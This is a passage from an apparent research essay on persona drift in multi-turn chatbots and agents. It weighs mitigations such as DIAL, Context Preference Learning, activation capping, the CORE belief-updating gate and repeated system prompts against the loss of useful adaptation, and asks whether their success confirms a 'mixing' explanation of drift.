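Practice with long conversations alone may not be enough. *DIAL* added earlier turns to half of the training requests, which reduced drift. But when a version of the model received the desired concept only in the first turn, it lost the concept from the second turn onwards, and its overall score was 0.12 out of 2 by turn 10. This result concerns a concept rather than a character, but it suggests that short training conversations are not the whole problem.

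*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* used Context Preference Learning to make agents depend less on their earlier replies. The method reduced attention to corresponding parts of those replies by 14.5% with the full history and 11% with shorter histories. This could help an agent recover from drift, but a companion that attends less to its own past replies might also lose the details that made it seem like the same character.

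### The cost to useful adaptation

The most serious objection to all these methods is that people use chatbots because chatbots adapt. Suppose a customer tells Marlow, the gardener from the garden shop, that her lemon tree will live in a heated greenhouse. With no context, the model would recommend planting a lemon tree 5% of the time, and based on her message alone, it would do so 90% of the time. With a λ of 0.8, it does so 73% of the time. Reducing λ to 0.3 would make it harder to talk Marlow into planting the tree outdoors, but the model would then give the correct recommendation for the greenhouse only about 31% of the time.

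The text that causes drift can also be useful. *ContextEcho* stopped a coding session at 25 points and asked models to choose the next tool call. With the session's own recent text, Sonnet 4.6 matched the details of the original call better than with text of the same length from an unrelated session, by 0.147 on average. The advantage was 0.324 when the recent text concerned the same task and only 0.024 when it did not. These figures exclude cases where the model produced no usable call, and counting those as failures reduced the average advantage to 0.105, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Still, removing recent text to reduce drift could also remove file names the agent needs.

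One reply is to strengthen only the part of the persona that needs protection. Capped Qwen still accepted the role of the inside-information broker, but it refused the user's unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The four ability tests partly support this reply, but none measures the quality of long role-play, and an author who wants a convincing villain might object to a model that keeps returning to a consultant's manner.

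Another reply is to decide separately whether each new piece of evidence should change a lasting belief. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, developed a system called CORE that does this for the user's profile. For each preference, it commits new evidence to the profile, defers a decision because the evidence is unclear, or ignores the evidence. The odds of one value over another then change according to

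$$\text{new log odds} = \text{old log odds} + g \times \text{evidence},$$

where g is zero unless CORE commits the evidence. For committed evidence, g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how relevant and clear the evidence is, whether it conflicts with the profile, and how confident the existing profile was.

Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 that a user is vegetarian. She asks for five meat recipes for a family party, and each request, taken at face value, doubles the odds that she eats meat. If the system counts all five, the odds become 20 to 32 and the profile wrongly favours her being a meat eater. If it discounts them because the recipes are for guests, the odds stay at 20 to 1. When she later says that she has started eating fish, the system can update her profile.

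Zhang and colleagues report that CORE improves personalised replies and makes the model more resistant to ambiguous or conflicting remarks. However, CORE protects the model's beliefs about the user, and the experiments do not test whether it would protect the model's own character. Its gate could also be slow to accept a real change in the user's preferences, because the system is trained to distrust remarks that conflict with the old profile.

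A developer could also make openness to good evidence part of the persona. Strengthening the persona would then help the model accept corrections as well as resist flattery. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it works only if the model can tell a good argument from repeated pressure, and none of these methods gives it that ability by itself.

### Does a successful remedy confirm the explanation?

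A method can work even if the mixing explanation is wrong. Repeating the system prompt, for example, could help for three reasons. Under the mixing explanation, it helps by adding recent evidence for the persona. It also makes a late round of conversation look more like the short dialogues that developers trained early chatbots on. And the reminder arrives as a message from the user, so an agreeable model would follow it.

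The success of split-softmax does not show that falling attention caused the fading, and the success of capping likewise does not show that the model moved along the axis by inferring a new character from the conversation.

Not all the details of the anchor experiment favour mixing. If each message reduced the weight of earlier text by a tenth, an anchor would have less than 0.01% of its original weight after 100 messages. Sonnet 5 still scored close to the maximum of 3 at that distance. That ceiling could hide some loss of influence, but the anchor seems to have worked as a standing instruction rather than as evidence that gradually loses weight.

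In a stricter test, researchers would predict the size of an effect before measuring it. They could first estimate how much one exchange in the default persona changes the log odds when the conversation is short. Suppose each exchange quadruples the odds in favour of the default, and a later conversation has made another character 32 times as likely as the default. If evidence adds fully, two exchanges should be too few and three should restore the default. Explanations based on agreeableness or short training don't predict that number. Activation steering calibrated to shift the log odds by as much as three exchanges should have the same effect, even though it adds no text for the model to obey.
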